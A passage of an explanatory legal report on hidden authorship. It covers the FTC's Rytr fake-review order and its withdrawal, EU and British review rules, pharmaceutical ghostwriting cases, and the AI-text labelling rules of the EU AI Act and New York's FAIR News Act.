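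Rytr agreed to settle, and in December 2024 the commissioners voted 3–2 for a final order that banned it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr dropped the review tool, and the order did not restrict its other writing tools, as the consumer group Truth in Advertising noted in *The Growing AI Conundrum*.

Ferguson's dissent traced the means-and-instrumentalities theory to a 1922 Supreme Court case in which a clothing company falsely labelled its goods as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the clothes knew the truth. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers. Courts later applied the theory to suppliers of illegal-lottery boards that had no honest use, and to a clockmaker that knew a licensee was using its trademark to deceive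 buyers.

Ferguson argued that Rytr was unlike any of these suppliers. It had made no false statement, its tool could help someone write an honest review, and the FTC had not alleged that it knew of any fraud. The complaint didn't identify any published review written with Rytr. Ferguson wrote that, under the FTC's reasoning, companies that make pencils or printers would also be breaking the law. He also cited the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that Sony could sell video recorders even though some buyers would use them to infringe copyright. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* argues that the case was novel because it held a company directly liable for what its customers might do, and that the involvement of AI was incidental.

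The Rytr order lasted about a year. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Ferguson was by then the FTC's chairman. On December 22, 2025, the FTC voted 2–0 to withdraw the order, the same day it sent the ten warning letters. The *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* adopted most of Ferguson's reasoning and found that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) interprets the letters and the withdrawal together as a shift from policing tools to policing the people who publish fakes.

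Ferguson was right that the tool had honest uses, as the customer with the kettle shows, but his argument is weaker for the heaviest users. It is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate thousands of reviews, and Ferguson himself accepted that a supplier is liable if it has reason to know that a customer will use its product to deceive. The FTC might have met his test if it had traced some of those reviews to real product pages and shown that Rytr had noticed the pattern, but it alleged neither.

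Even if the order had been permanent, it would probably have done little to reduce the supply of fake reviews. It applied to one company and covered only services built or advertised for writing reviews, while any general-purpose chatbot can write fake reviews on request.

### The EU and British bans

European lawmakers have put more responsibility on the websites that display reviews. The American rule exempts businesses that merely host reviews, and the FTC declined to add duties for review platforms, saying such duties were beyond the scope of its rulemaking.

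The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned traders from submitting or commissioning false reviews since May 2022. It also forbids them to say reviews come from real customers unless they have taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. A trader that displays reviews must tell shoppers whether and how it makes sure that reviewers bought or used the product. This disclosure covers the trader's checks rather than how the reviews were written, and a trader that does no checking can comply by saying so.

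Britain went further in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose rules on reviews took effect in April 2025. Businesses that publish reviews must take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority, the consumer regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. The Act counts a review as fake if it claims to reflect a person's genuine experience but does not, so a truthful review remains lawful even if a chatbot wrote it.

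## Ghostwriting: where hidden authorship is accepted and where it is not

People may sign a truthful review that somebody else worded, or even a whole book, and few readers feel cheated when they find out. Prince Harry's memoir Spare (2023) has only his name on the cover, although the journalist J. R. Moehringer wrote it with him. Politicians deliver speeches written by their staff, and chief executives sign opinion articles written by the press office.

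### Why the law rarely requires a ghostwriter's name

Neither American nor European law contains a general duty to tell readers who wrote a text. Consumer law could apply if the writer's identity were a material fact, but people who buy a celebrity's memoir are mostly paying for the celebrity's life and opinions. Copyright law deals with credit, but for the writer's benefit, and a reader could not enforce a right to credit in Britain, France or the United States. A British writer has a right to be named and can waive it in writing. A writer in France cannot waive the right, so a ghostwriter there may be able to claim credit even after signing a contract to stay silent. American law gives book writers no comparable right.

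Contracts settle most questions of credit and responsibility in ghostwriting. A ghostwriter typically hands over the copyright for a fee, sometimes with a share of the royalties. The contract also specifies whether the ghostwriter is named on the cover after the word "with", named in the acknowledgments, or not named at all, and a confidentiality clause may forbid any mention of the job. The named author usually guarantees to the publisher that the book is original and does not libel anyone, so the publisher knows whom to hold responsible.

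Ghostwriting is usually defended on the grounds that the named person adopts the text. A senator who reads a draft speech, changes what she disagrees with and delivers it has taken a public position, and voters can hold her to it. Learning the speechwriter's name would tell them little. But this defence works only if she read the draft and could change it, and if the speechwriter was not secretly working for somebody else. In medicine, drug companies routinely broke the second condition and sometimes the first.

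### The Vioxx and hormone therapy documents

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Patients sued, and Joseph Ross and colleagues analysed internal documents from the lawsuits in the medical journal JAMA in 2008. Merck employees had prepared manuscripts reporting clinical trials, alone or with publishing companies, and then recruited academics, who were often listed as first or second author. For review articles, which summarise existing research, Merck's marketing staff planned the manuscripts and hired companies to write them. Merck offered a fee to the academic it recruited, who was commonly the sole named author.

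Ross and colleagues also checked what 96 published articles on the drug had disclosed. Of the 24 trial reports, 22 mentioned Merck's funding. Only 36 of the 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or whether the company had paid the author.

Some of the team had worked as paid consultants for people suing Merck, which they disclosed. A critic writing in The Rheumatologist, a magazine for specialists in joint disease, searched the same documents and confirmed several examples of ghostwriting but disputed others. One review's sole author appeared in the documents only because someone else's grant application to a different company cited the author's article. The figures are therefore better evidence of how often articles failed to disclose money from Merck than of how many were ghostwritten.

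Documents from the litigation against Wyeth show the process in more detail. Wyeth sold Premarin and Prempro, hormone treatments for menopause, and more than 14,000 plaintiffs sued it over breast cancer that developed while patients were taking Prempro. A court unsealed about 1,500 documents at the request of the journal PLoS Medicine and The New York Times. Fugh-Berman (2010), who had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, used them in *The Haunting of Medical Journals* to reconstruct how Wyeth worked with the company DesignWrite.

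DesignWrite wrote a first draft and sent it to Wyeth. It revised the draft using Wyeth's comments, sent the second draft to the academic whose name would appear on the article, and added any changes the academic made. It also helped submit the article and sometimes answered the journal's reviewers. Between 1997 and 2003, it produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on Wyeth's hormone products. It charged $25,000 for each of four trial reports and, at first, $20,000 for a review. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the academics for signing.

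Some of the academics questioned the arrangement. One asked whether she would be "more of an 'editor' rather than the major writer", complained of factual errors, and withheld her name until DesignWrite had made her many changes. Another tried to have the ghostwriter credited as a co-author and failed. In general, however, academics could make revisions only if they kept the marketing messages. For one paper, the ghostwriter had instructions to discuss why progestins, a type of hormone in Prempro, might not be responsible for breast cancer. The paper appeared in 2003 and argued that the evidence against progestins was inconsistent, although a large randomised trial had found a year earlier that hormone therapy increased the risk of breast cancer.

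Doctors sometimes saw a disclosure. Wyeth spent about $413,000 on a meeting of experts, a journal supplement based on it, and the supplement's accreditation as medical training. The publisher mailed the supplement to 128,000 doctors with a note acknowledging "an unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth and a disclaimer that the opinions were the authors' own. Neither mentioned that DesignWrite had drafted the articles or that Wyeth's marketing department had commented on them. A careful reader would have learned that Wyeth paid for the supplement but drawn the wrong conclusion about who controlled its content.

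### Authorship criteria and their enforcement

Academics who sign a paper claim to have done the thinking behind it. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a critique of industry ghostwriting, calls authorship "an assertion of intellectual responsibility". The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose criteria many journals follow, requires an author to have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data, drafted the text or revised it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for the whole. Journals refuse to list a chatbot as an author because it cannot meet the last condition.

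People who helped but do not meet all four conditions belong in the acknowledgments. *Medical Ghost-Writing* (Langdon-Neuner, 2008) counts any unacknowledged help with the writing as ghostwriting, but warns that an acknowledgment can be badly worded and does not give the named authors access to the raw data.

These criteria do not require an author to write the first draft. Many journals let researchers hire a professional writer if the article acknowledges the writer's role, as Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues (2009) explain in *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* Stern and Lemmens's *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting* recommends such an acknowledgment as the remedy when the researchers keep control of the data and the final analysis. It proposes holding academics liable for fraud if they lend their names to research that a company controls.

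Estimates of how common ghostwriting is depend heavily on the definition. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) compared the plans for 44 company trials approved in Copenhagen in 1994–1995 with the resulting articles. It counted anyone who wrote the plan, analysed the statistics or wrote the manuscript as a ghost author if the article neither listed them as an author nor acknowledged them. By that definition, 33 of the 44 articles (75%) had a ghost author, but most of the ghost authors were statisticians, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a hired writer composed the text.

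The scandals did not bring quick reform. PLoS Medicine's editors called for strong action in *Ghostwriting* (2009), but their follow-up, *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011), was subtitled "New Perspectives but Few Solutions in Sight". *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* likewise found that complaints had increased over a decade while little else had changed. That is a judgment by critics of ghostwriting rather than a new count, but two well-known cases also suggest that journals act slowly.

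In 2000 a toxicology journal published a review concluding that the weedkiller Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In 2017 lawsuits against its maker, Monsanto, made public an email in which an employee proposed saving money on another paper by "us doing the writing", while outside scientists would "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way.

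The journal retracted the review in November 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Its co-editor-in-chief said that nobody had complained to him directly until that year. In 2017, the only surviving author's college found no evidence that he had broken its ghostwriting policy. Bayer, which bought Monsanto, maintains that the review's acknowledgments properly credited Monsanto's scientists.

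One reason the journal gave for the retraction, in a notice quoted by Nestle (2026), was that uncertainty over which parts Monsanto employees had written cast doubt on the integrity of the conclusions. The retraction did not depend on proof that the conclusion was wrong. The journal also criticised the authors for relying on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed. The toxicologists Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues have called for the retraction to be reversed.

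The second case is a 2001 article on Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant Paxil in teenagers. The article presented the drug as safe and effective, but a 2015 reanalysis of the trial found that it was neither. Critics allege that a ghostwriter wrote the article, but its authors deny this. After more than 20 years of criticism, the journal first flagged the article in September 2025 by attaching an expression of concern (Retraction Watch, *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher*, 2025).

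The critic, a lawyer, had sued under the District of Columbia's consumer protection law to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the case in March 2026 because the lawyer had not plausibly shown that a journal article was a consumer good, meaning something people normally use for personal, household or family purposes (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026).

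### Refunds for James Frey's readers

A memoir fits that definition much better, and readers of James Frey's *A Million Little Pieces*, a memoir about addiction and recovery, did get their money back. The book became hugely popular after Oprah Winfrey chose it for her television book club in 2005. In January 2006 the website The Smoking Gun revealed that Frey had invented parts of it.

In the lawsuits that followed, readers claimed that Frey and his publisher, Random House, had sold them a partly fictional story as a true one. The suits did not concern who had written the book. The claims included consumer fraud and breach of contract, and according to FindLaw's *The Lawsuits Over James Frey's A Million Little Pieces*, readers in Seattle also wanted compensation for the time they had spent reading it.

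Frey and Random House settled for up to $2.35 million without admitting wrongdoing. To get a refund, readers had to swear that they had bought the book because they believed it was a memoir. CBS News' *Agreement Reached In James Frey Suits* reports that those without a receipt had to send in page 163 of the hardcover or the front cover of the paperback. Only 1,729 people applied, at a total cost of $27,348, while the lawyers received about $783,000, according to an Associated Press report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Random House also agreed to put a warning in the book. Shops had sold another 93,738 copies in the seven months after the scandal broke. Either most readers did not mind very much, or they did not think $14.95 was worth the trouble of making a claim.

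The settlement is weak support for a wider right to the truth about a book. A lawyer for the American publishers' association told Today that he knew of no other consumer-fraud case over a memoir. Readers later sued the cyclist Lance Armstrong over books in which he denied doping. The ABA Journal's *Lance Armstrong is protected by First Amendment in fraud suit* reports that a federal judge in California held that free-speech law fully protected the books, and also protected their marketing because it was "inextricably intertwined" with the contents. Courts have disagreed about marketing, however, and Publishers Weekly's *A Million Little Lawsuits* (2006) notes that some treat book jackets as ordinary advertising. Someone who bought a memoir and then discovered it was ghostwritten would have a harder case than Frey's readers if the story was true.

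### The analogy between AI and a ghostwriter

The public mostly tolerates hidden authorship when the named person vouches for the content, and attacks the practice when it hides somebody's interest or leaves nobody responsible. By that standard, much AI drafting looks like ordinary ghostwriting. An executive who tells a chatbot what she thinks, corrects its draft and signs the result is doing what executives have long done with press officers, and is just as answerable for it. The chatbot's work is not normally paid for by a company with a drug to sell, as DesignWrite's was. Chatbots also give the same help to people who could never afford a ghostwriter.

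The romance novelist Coral Hart, who writes with AI, knows of authors who employ more than a dozen ghostwriters, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). If readers have no right to know about a dozen ghostwriters, it is hard to see why they should have a right to know about software. The EU's exemption for reviewed text follows similar reasoning.

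The analogy between ghostwriting and machine-written text is weakest on whether anyone has vouched for the text. A human ghostwriter interviews the client, notices when two stories conflict, and can refuse to write something false. A model may add a plausible detail that no person has believed or checked, so the client has to catch every error when reading the text. A human ghostwriter is also a potential witness. Investigators could reconstruct Wyeth's arrangements because the people involved had written to one another about them.

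It is easier to sign text carelessly when it is cheap to produce. At $20,000 a review, Wyeth had reason to pay attention to each one. According to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), Hart has written 370 novels with AI under 21 pen names since 2025 and advises other authors not to disclose their use of it. That is more than one novel every two days, which leaves little time to revise each one closely. A romance novel that its author has not checked does little harm, but a newspaper that published articles without checking them could not honestly claim to stand behind them.

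Hidden machine authorship can harm a publisher even when readers do not object to it. A ghostwriter can transfer the copyright in a manuscript, but American law does not protect machine-generated material without sufficient human authorship, as SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) points out. A publisher that unknowingly buys such a text may be unable to stop others from copying it.

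Casdorff's columns in Tagesspiegel are a harder case because he may have read and agreed with every word, which would have left him nothing to disclose if adopting a text were enough. Readers accept that a senator has a speechwriter, but they expect a columnist to write his own columns, so they would probably have objected just as strongly if a junior colleague had secretly drafted Casdorff's. This part of the complaint depends on what readers take a byline to mean on a particular kind of text, and has little to do with machines.

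## The European Union's rule on AI-written text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has required a label on some AI-written texts. Whether a text needs one depends on who can read it, what it is about and what people did with it before publication, not on what readers expect from a byline. Article 50(4) also contains a stricter rule for deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio and video that could pass for genuine. A newspaper that prints a convincing AI-made photograph of a real minister must label it, even if editors have checked it.

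The Act deals with text in two sentences, so most of the detail comes from the European Commission's guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July, approved only their content. They would not apply until the Commission formally adopted them, which it would do once they had been translated into all the EU's languages. Publishers therefore had to start labelling before the guidelines took effect. By 5 November, the Commission's website described the guidelines as adopted and offered them in 23 languages, every official EU language except Romanian. It gave no separate date for the formal adoption.

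### Who must label

The duty falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses an AI system professionally. In a newsroom this is normally the publishing company, not the journalist who typed the prompt. According to the European Commission, a company remains the deployer when freelancers use AI on its behalf and under its control. The duty also extends to publishers outside the EU that direct AI-written text at readers inside it, so an American newspaper that sells subscriptions there would probably have to comply.

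People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to label the text, but a blogger who regularly earns money from a website counts as a professional. A social network or web host that only carries somebody else's text is not a deployer.

The guidelines do not cover a columnist who uses a chatbot without telling the publisher. Under the guidelines, the deployer is whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use an AI system and for how it is used, and a publisher that knew nothing about the chatbot made no such decision. A regulator might hold the columnist responsible, or it might decide that the publisher's control over its contributors is enough to make the publisher responsible. If only the columnist were responsible, publishers would have less reason to ask their writers whether they use AI.

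### Which texts the rule covers

A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, whether or not they have to pay. The rule does not cover private letters, internal company memos or messages in a small closed chat group. It also does not cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for one user, even if the chatbot gives thousands of other people nearly the same summary.

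The text must also aim to inform the public, which the European Commission takes to mean communicating knowledge, facts or opinions. Because opinions are included, newspaper columns and editorials meet this condition. Very short texts that convey nothing of substance don't count.

Finally, the text must concern a matter of public interest. The Commission interprets this broadly to include politics, the courts, public services, health, the environment and consumer safety, as well as economic, scientific and cultural developments that people might debate. Its examples include a lifestyle website's article on how different diets affect a disease in middle-aged women and a listed company's report to investors. The rule normally excludes advertising copy and product descriptions, but the Commission makes an exception for claims about subjects such as health, safety or sustainability. An advertisement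 for a running shoe might therefore need a label if it promised fewer knee injuries, but not if it only praised the shoe's colour.

The guidelines give no examples from sport, cookery or celebrity news. A Sunday football match probably isn't a matter of public interest, but the club's unpaid taxes probably are. The Commission says that what counts as a matter of public interest can change over time. A newspaper that didn't want to classify every item could apply the same review to all of them.

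### What counts as human review

A text that meets all these conditions needs a label unless it qualifies for the human-review exemption. To qualify, it must have had either human review or editorial control, and someone must hold editorial responsibility for publishing it.

For human review, the European Commission expects someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually uses the power to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance, including factual accuracy and the reliability of its sources. The Act requires only one of the two. The Commission expects fact-checking in both, so in practice the main difference is who does it.

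Correcting spelling and grammar is not enough to exempt a text from labelling, and neither is quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content. A publisher also cannot rely on automated checks or on an editorial policy that nobody applied to the text. In the Commission's example, articles would need a label if a second AI system reviewed and edited them and a human editor then gave them a superficial grammar check. A good model might catch more errors than a tired sub-editor, so the exemption makes more sense as a rule about accountability than about accuracy.

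A publisher also loses the exemption if an AI system rewrites or adds to a text after the editor has approved it, because nobody has checked the final text. For example, if an editor approves an article and the newspaper's software then shortens it for a mobile app, the shorter version needs either its own review or a label. Only substantive changes remove the exemption, so an automatic correction to a comma presumably does not.

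The second condition of the exemption is editorial responsibility, which covers both the review and the publication. An individual, an editorial board or a publishing company can hold it. The Commission wants the holder's identity and contact details to be easy to find, for example in a website's legal information or a printed publication's list of staff. The idea comes from media law, but a research centre or a public agency can also hold editorial responsibility for its own texts.

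### How the rule applies to a summary, a novel and a climate book

In one of the European Commission's examples, a newspaper's website carries an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision. The summary is on a public website, conveys facts and concerns local government, so the newspaper must label it unless someone has checked the summary itself. This applies even though a person wrote the original article. If the editor-in-chief has checked the summary and the publishing company holds editorial responsibility, no label is necessary, even if the wording hasn't changed.

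An AI-generated fantasy novel needs no label even if nobody read it before it went on sale, because it is not meant to inform the public about a matter of public interest. The romances that Coral Hart writes with AI would presumably be outside the rule for the same reason.

By contrast, an AI-generated book on climate change needs a label if its author publishes it through an online shop without a competent review, because the subject is clearly of public interest. The author must label it, since the shop only distributes the book. The author could avoid the label by having a knowledgeable person review the book and by accepting editorial responsibility for it.

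The guidelines do not require the reviewer to be someone other than the author. A climate scientist could perhaps review a book she had drafted with AI, while an author who knew nothing about the climate could not. Amazon's simpler rule would require both the novelist and the climate author to report the AI-generated text to the company.

A weather institute that posts an AI-generated storm warning on social media must label it if nobody has reviewed it. A safety warning needs no label if a public official approves it first and the agency takes responsibility for it. When a warning is urgent, the institute would do better to label it than to wait for an official. Unreviewed police warnings about a terrorist threat can fall under a separate exemption, which applies if the law authorises the use of AI to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

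Publishers do not have to label AI-written articles that they published before 2 August 2026, but the rule applies to articles written before that date and published on or after it.

### The label and the Code of Practice

The label must be clear, distinct from its surroundings and visible by the time a reader first encounters the text. The European Commission rules out notices that readers could easily miss, such as a sentence in the terms of use or a notice behind several menus. For an article, it gives the start of the text as an example of when the label should appear. A note at the foot of the page, like The Plain Dealer's, would probably come too late. However, a European paper would not need a label if it reviewed its AI-drafted stories as carefully as the rule requires.

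A voluntary Code of Practice gives more specific instructions. Six independent experts drafted it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). One part covers the machine-readable marks that AI suppliers must add, and the other is for deployers, including publishers.

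Under the Code, the main visual element of a label is the abbreviation "AI" in capital letters. A publisher can use its own design or one of the EU's free icons. One icon adds the word "generated", another adds "modified", and a basic version has only the abbreviation. The EU tested the designs on users in several member states and found that those with an added word were clearer and easier to notice. For text, the label can go above the article, near the headline or in the publication details at the beginning. If AI wrote only one part, the publisher may label that part alone.

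Readers learn more from a choice between "generated" and "modified" than from a single label, but they still cannot tell from it whether a person did the reporting. Signatories to the Code can add an optional second layer of information explaining what the AI changed. The Code's stated purpose is to inform people of the material's artificial origin, not to tell them whether to trust it, so the label is not meant as a judgement of quality.

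Signing the Code makes it easier to show compliance, because the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way of doing so. National authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it. Other publishers must show that their own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. Authorities can also consider a publisher's adherence to the Code when setting fines.

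By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed the part for deployers, according to the European Commission. They include the airline Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari and the European Court of Auditors. The news organisations include the Lithuanian sites 15min, Delfi and Lrytas and several Greek ones, but few of Europe's best-known newspapers have signed. Not signing doesn't show that a newspaper intends to ignore the law, because one that expects an editor to review every article has little to gain from promising to use a label it may never need.

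### The position of media companies

Established media companies can qualify for the exemption by applying their existing editorial procedures if they count as media service providers under the European Media Freedom Act, an EU law on editorial independence and the media market (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Other signatories must set up or maintain a review policy, name the person or organisation with editorial responsibility, and describe the staff and procedures they use for reviews. The Code does not require them to document the review of each text.

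Some journalists' organisations wanted a stronger guarantee that regulators would not interfere with editors. Nyrud and Carlén (2026), in *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI forordningen*, argued on behalf of the Norwegian and Swedish journalists' unions that the exemption did not call for detailed regulation of editorial work. They proposed that authorities presume editorial control at certain media outlets that accept legal responsibility for what they publish. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, also wanted the labelling standards to take account of the editorial rules its members already follow, although its letter to the Commission was largely about deepfakes.

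The unions have good reason to be concerned. A regulator that can ask how an editor checked an article about the government could use that power to pressure the newspaper. But a presumption would also protect careless publishers. A company could accept legal responsibility for thousands of AI-written articles and leave most of them unread, hoping that few people would sue.

The European Commission did not adopt a general presumption in its guidelines. It lets media companies rely on their existing procedures but also requires editors to exercise control in practice, and it is unclear how regulators will reconcile these positions. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* points out that a media company may in effect claim the exemption when it declares under the Media Freedom Act that it exercises editorial oversight. Such a declaration cannot show that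 anyone checked a particular article, because it only describes how the company works in general.

### Does the exemption buy real review?

When the Commission published the Code in June 2026, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said that "Europeans have a right to know whether what they see, hear or read" was made or altered by AI. The Act gives them a much weaker right for text, because the exemption can cover most of what a professional newsroom publishes.

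*AI-generated journalism*, an article on news organisations' use of generative AI, raised a similar objection before the guidelines existed. It argued that Article 50 left many uncertainties and risked doing too little to protect readers from manipulation. The guidelines have reduced the uncertainty about what counts as review, but they do not give readers any way to find out whether AI wrote an article that an editor approved.

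The case for the exemption is that it rewards publishers for checking their texts. A website that posts hundreds of unread AI articles a day must either label them or pay people to review them. For readers who worry mainly about errors, a checked article without a label is more useful than an unchecked article with one. A universal label would remove this incentive, because publishers would have to print it whether or not anyone had checked the text.

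This argument is strongest for websites that previously published AI text without checking it. The Act may not lead newspapers that already employ editors to review more. They might review less if they use AI to publish more articles with the same staff. An editor who approves 200 AI-written summaries in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each one, which is rarely enough to check the facts. Such hurried approval would not count as review under the guidelines, but a reader could not tell the difference, and a regulator might struggle to prove that the editor had rushed.

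A brief record of who checked each article, when, and against which sources would make the exemption easier to verify. The Code lets publishers decide whether to keep additional information about a review. Requiring records would add work, and the records would need protection so that regulators could not use them to identify confidential sources. Without records, outsiders have to take much of the review on trust. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) treats the rule as a question of how newsrooms organise editorial responsibility, and the centre is studying how European news organisations interpret it. The study may show whether they have changed their procedures or are using existing ones to qualify for the exemption.

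### Enforcement so far

National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act as part of the EU's system for product regulation, handle most complaints about unlabelled text. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the EU's own institutions. The Commission's AI Office has a limited role, mainly where a company deploys an AI system built on its own general-purpose model. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative.

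Many countries were slow to prepare. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would serve as their single point of contact for market surveillance, although the deadline was 2 August 2025. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, cites a European Parliament briefing on the delays.

Publishers had no transitional period for labels, but companies that supply AI had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). By early December, there was no sign of a fine or a published decision against a publisher for leaving a text unlabelled. Four months is a short time for an investigation, so the absence of penalties is weak evidence of how strict the authorities will be.

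The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a media group with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of up to €30 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a local news site with a turnover of €2 million could face a fine of at most €60,000. The European Commission expects authorities to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether the publisher acted deliberately.

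## New York's bill and the free-speech objection

Under New York's FAIR News Act (S.8451-B), whether a text needs an AI label would usually depend on how much of the writing a person contributed. A publisher could not avoid the label by checking the text, as a European publisher can. The Post-Journal reported that the state legislature passed the bill in June 2026, by 53 votes to 7 in the Senate and 130 to 1 in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December to sign or veto it, and by early December there was no report that she had done either. If she signs, the law will take effect 60 days later.

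### What the bill requires

The final text, published by the New York State Senate, applies to news outlets in any medium, including those that cover only weather, traffic, sports or entertainment. It sets no minimum size, so a one-person newsletter about high-school basketball would have the same duty as The New York Times. The EU's rule would normally not apply to such a newsletter, because it covers only matters of public interest. The phrase "entertainment reports or programming" could include a television drama, although a court would probably read it more narrowly, since the legislature's findings are all about news.

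Publishers outside New York would also have to comply, because the bill covers anything "accessible within the state of New York". Readers in Buffalo, for example, can read the Cleveland Plain Dealer's AI-drafted stories online. If the bill applied to them, the paper's note at the foot of the page would be in the wrong place and probably use the wrong words. The bill requires a label stating that the content "was substantially created by generative artificial intelligence", which is blunter than the paper's "with assistance from AI tools".

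In the Senate debate, the bill's sponsor, Patricia Fahy, said that spell check and similar help would not trigger the label. She and George Borrello, a Republican who voted no, also argued over who would decide whether a text was "substantially composed" by AI. In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026), Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, asked, "Is polishing grammar okay but using it for research is not okay?" The wording suggests that research would not trigger the label, since a reporter who finds documents with AI and then writes the story has composed it herself. It is much less clear whether the label would apply to a draft that a reporter and a chatbot have repeatedly revised in turn.

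The attorney general would enforce the bill and could ask a court for an injunction, an order forbidding further violations, after giving the publisher at least five days' notice. The bill doesn't specify whether each unlabelled article is a separate offence. If a court decided that it was, a website with 1,000 unlabelled articles could be fined almost $5 million, at $1,000 for the first and $5,000 for each later one.

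A publisher could be liable without knowing that AI was used. In its *NY Legislative Update*, the New York State Broadcasters Association objected that a local station might break the law by running a story from a national or international news supplier that had used AI without telling the station. Broadcasters made a similar complaint about hidden sponsors in the 1950s, and the FCC answered that stations should have asked. A station could ask its suppliers about AI too, but the bill would not protect it if a supplier lied.

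### What lawmakers removed

Fahy's original bill dealt mostly with labour. The version that the New York State Senate printed in July 2025 would have required news employers to tell their staff when and how they used generative AI to create content. Employers would have had to get a journalist's consent before letting anyone train a model on the journalist's work, and give the journalist a chance to bargain over payment. The bill would also have barred employers from using generative AI in a way that eliminated anyone's job, reduced their hours or transferred their duties, and would have required them to protect confidential sources from AI systems.

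Under another section, someone with the power to approve, change or reject AI-generated material had to review it before publication. The EU lets a publisher review a text instead of labelling it, but Fahy's original bill required both.

According to the text from the New York State Senate, lawmakers cut all of this in the first amended version, leaving only the public label and no means of enforcing it. The second amendment added the attorney general's powers. Under this final version, a publisher could print AI articles that nobody had read, as long as it labelled them. The legislature's finding about preserving "human news work" stayed in every version, although nothing left in the bill directly protects anyone's job.

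### The copyright exemption

All three versions exempt content that is "eligible for copyright registration". This covers any work of a kind that the US Copyright Office could accept, even if the publisher never registers it.

American copyright requires a human author. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose owner had named a computer system as its only author. Most newsroom texts are less clear-cut, because both a person and a model worked on them. The Copyright Office said in a January 2025 report that someone who only types prompts is not the author of the output, because prompts alone do not give enough control over it. A person can claim the passages they wrote, creative changes they made to the machine's text, and a creative selection or arrangement of machine-made material. The office decides case by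 case and sets no minimum percentage of human work.

Kris Kashtanova wrote the story and arranged the pages of the comic book Zarya of the Dawn, and the image generator Midjourney produced the pictures. In 2023, the U.S. Copyright Office accepted copyright in the text and the arrangement but refused to protect the individual pictures.

A newspaper page can be a similar mixture, and the New York bill does not specify whether "content" means the page, the article or the part that a model wrote. Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, quotes the Copyright Office's position that including AI material in a larger copyrightable work does not affect protection "for the work as a whole". If New York's courts judged each article as a whole, two original paragraphs by a reporter might exempt ten chatbot-written paragraphs from disclosure.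 The New York State Broadcasters Association expects the law to have little practical effect, because nearly everything its members broadcast is eligible for copyright.

The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), an opinion article from a think tank that opposes the bill, makes nearly the opposite complaint. It argues that every newsroom would have to answer an unsettled question of copyright law for each article and picture, and that many would label everything to be safe or stop using AI. Both predictions could come true for different publishers. A television network can pay a lawyer to confirm that its programmes are exempt, while a three-person website may decide it is easier to avoid AI.

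If a publisher labelled everything, competitors could assume they were free to copy its articles, because the bill requires a label only on text that copyright does not protect. Publishers therefore have a commercial reason to make sure that a person writes enough of each text, which is roughly what the unions want.

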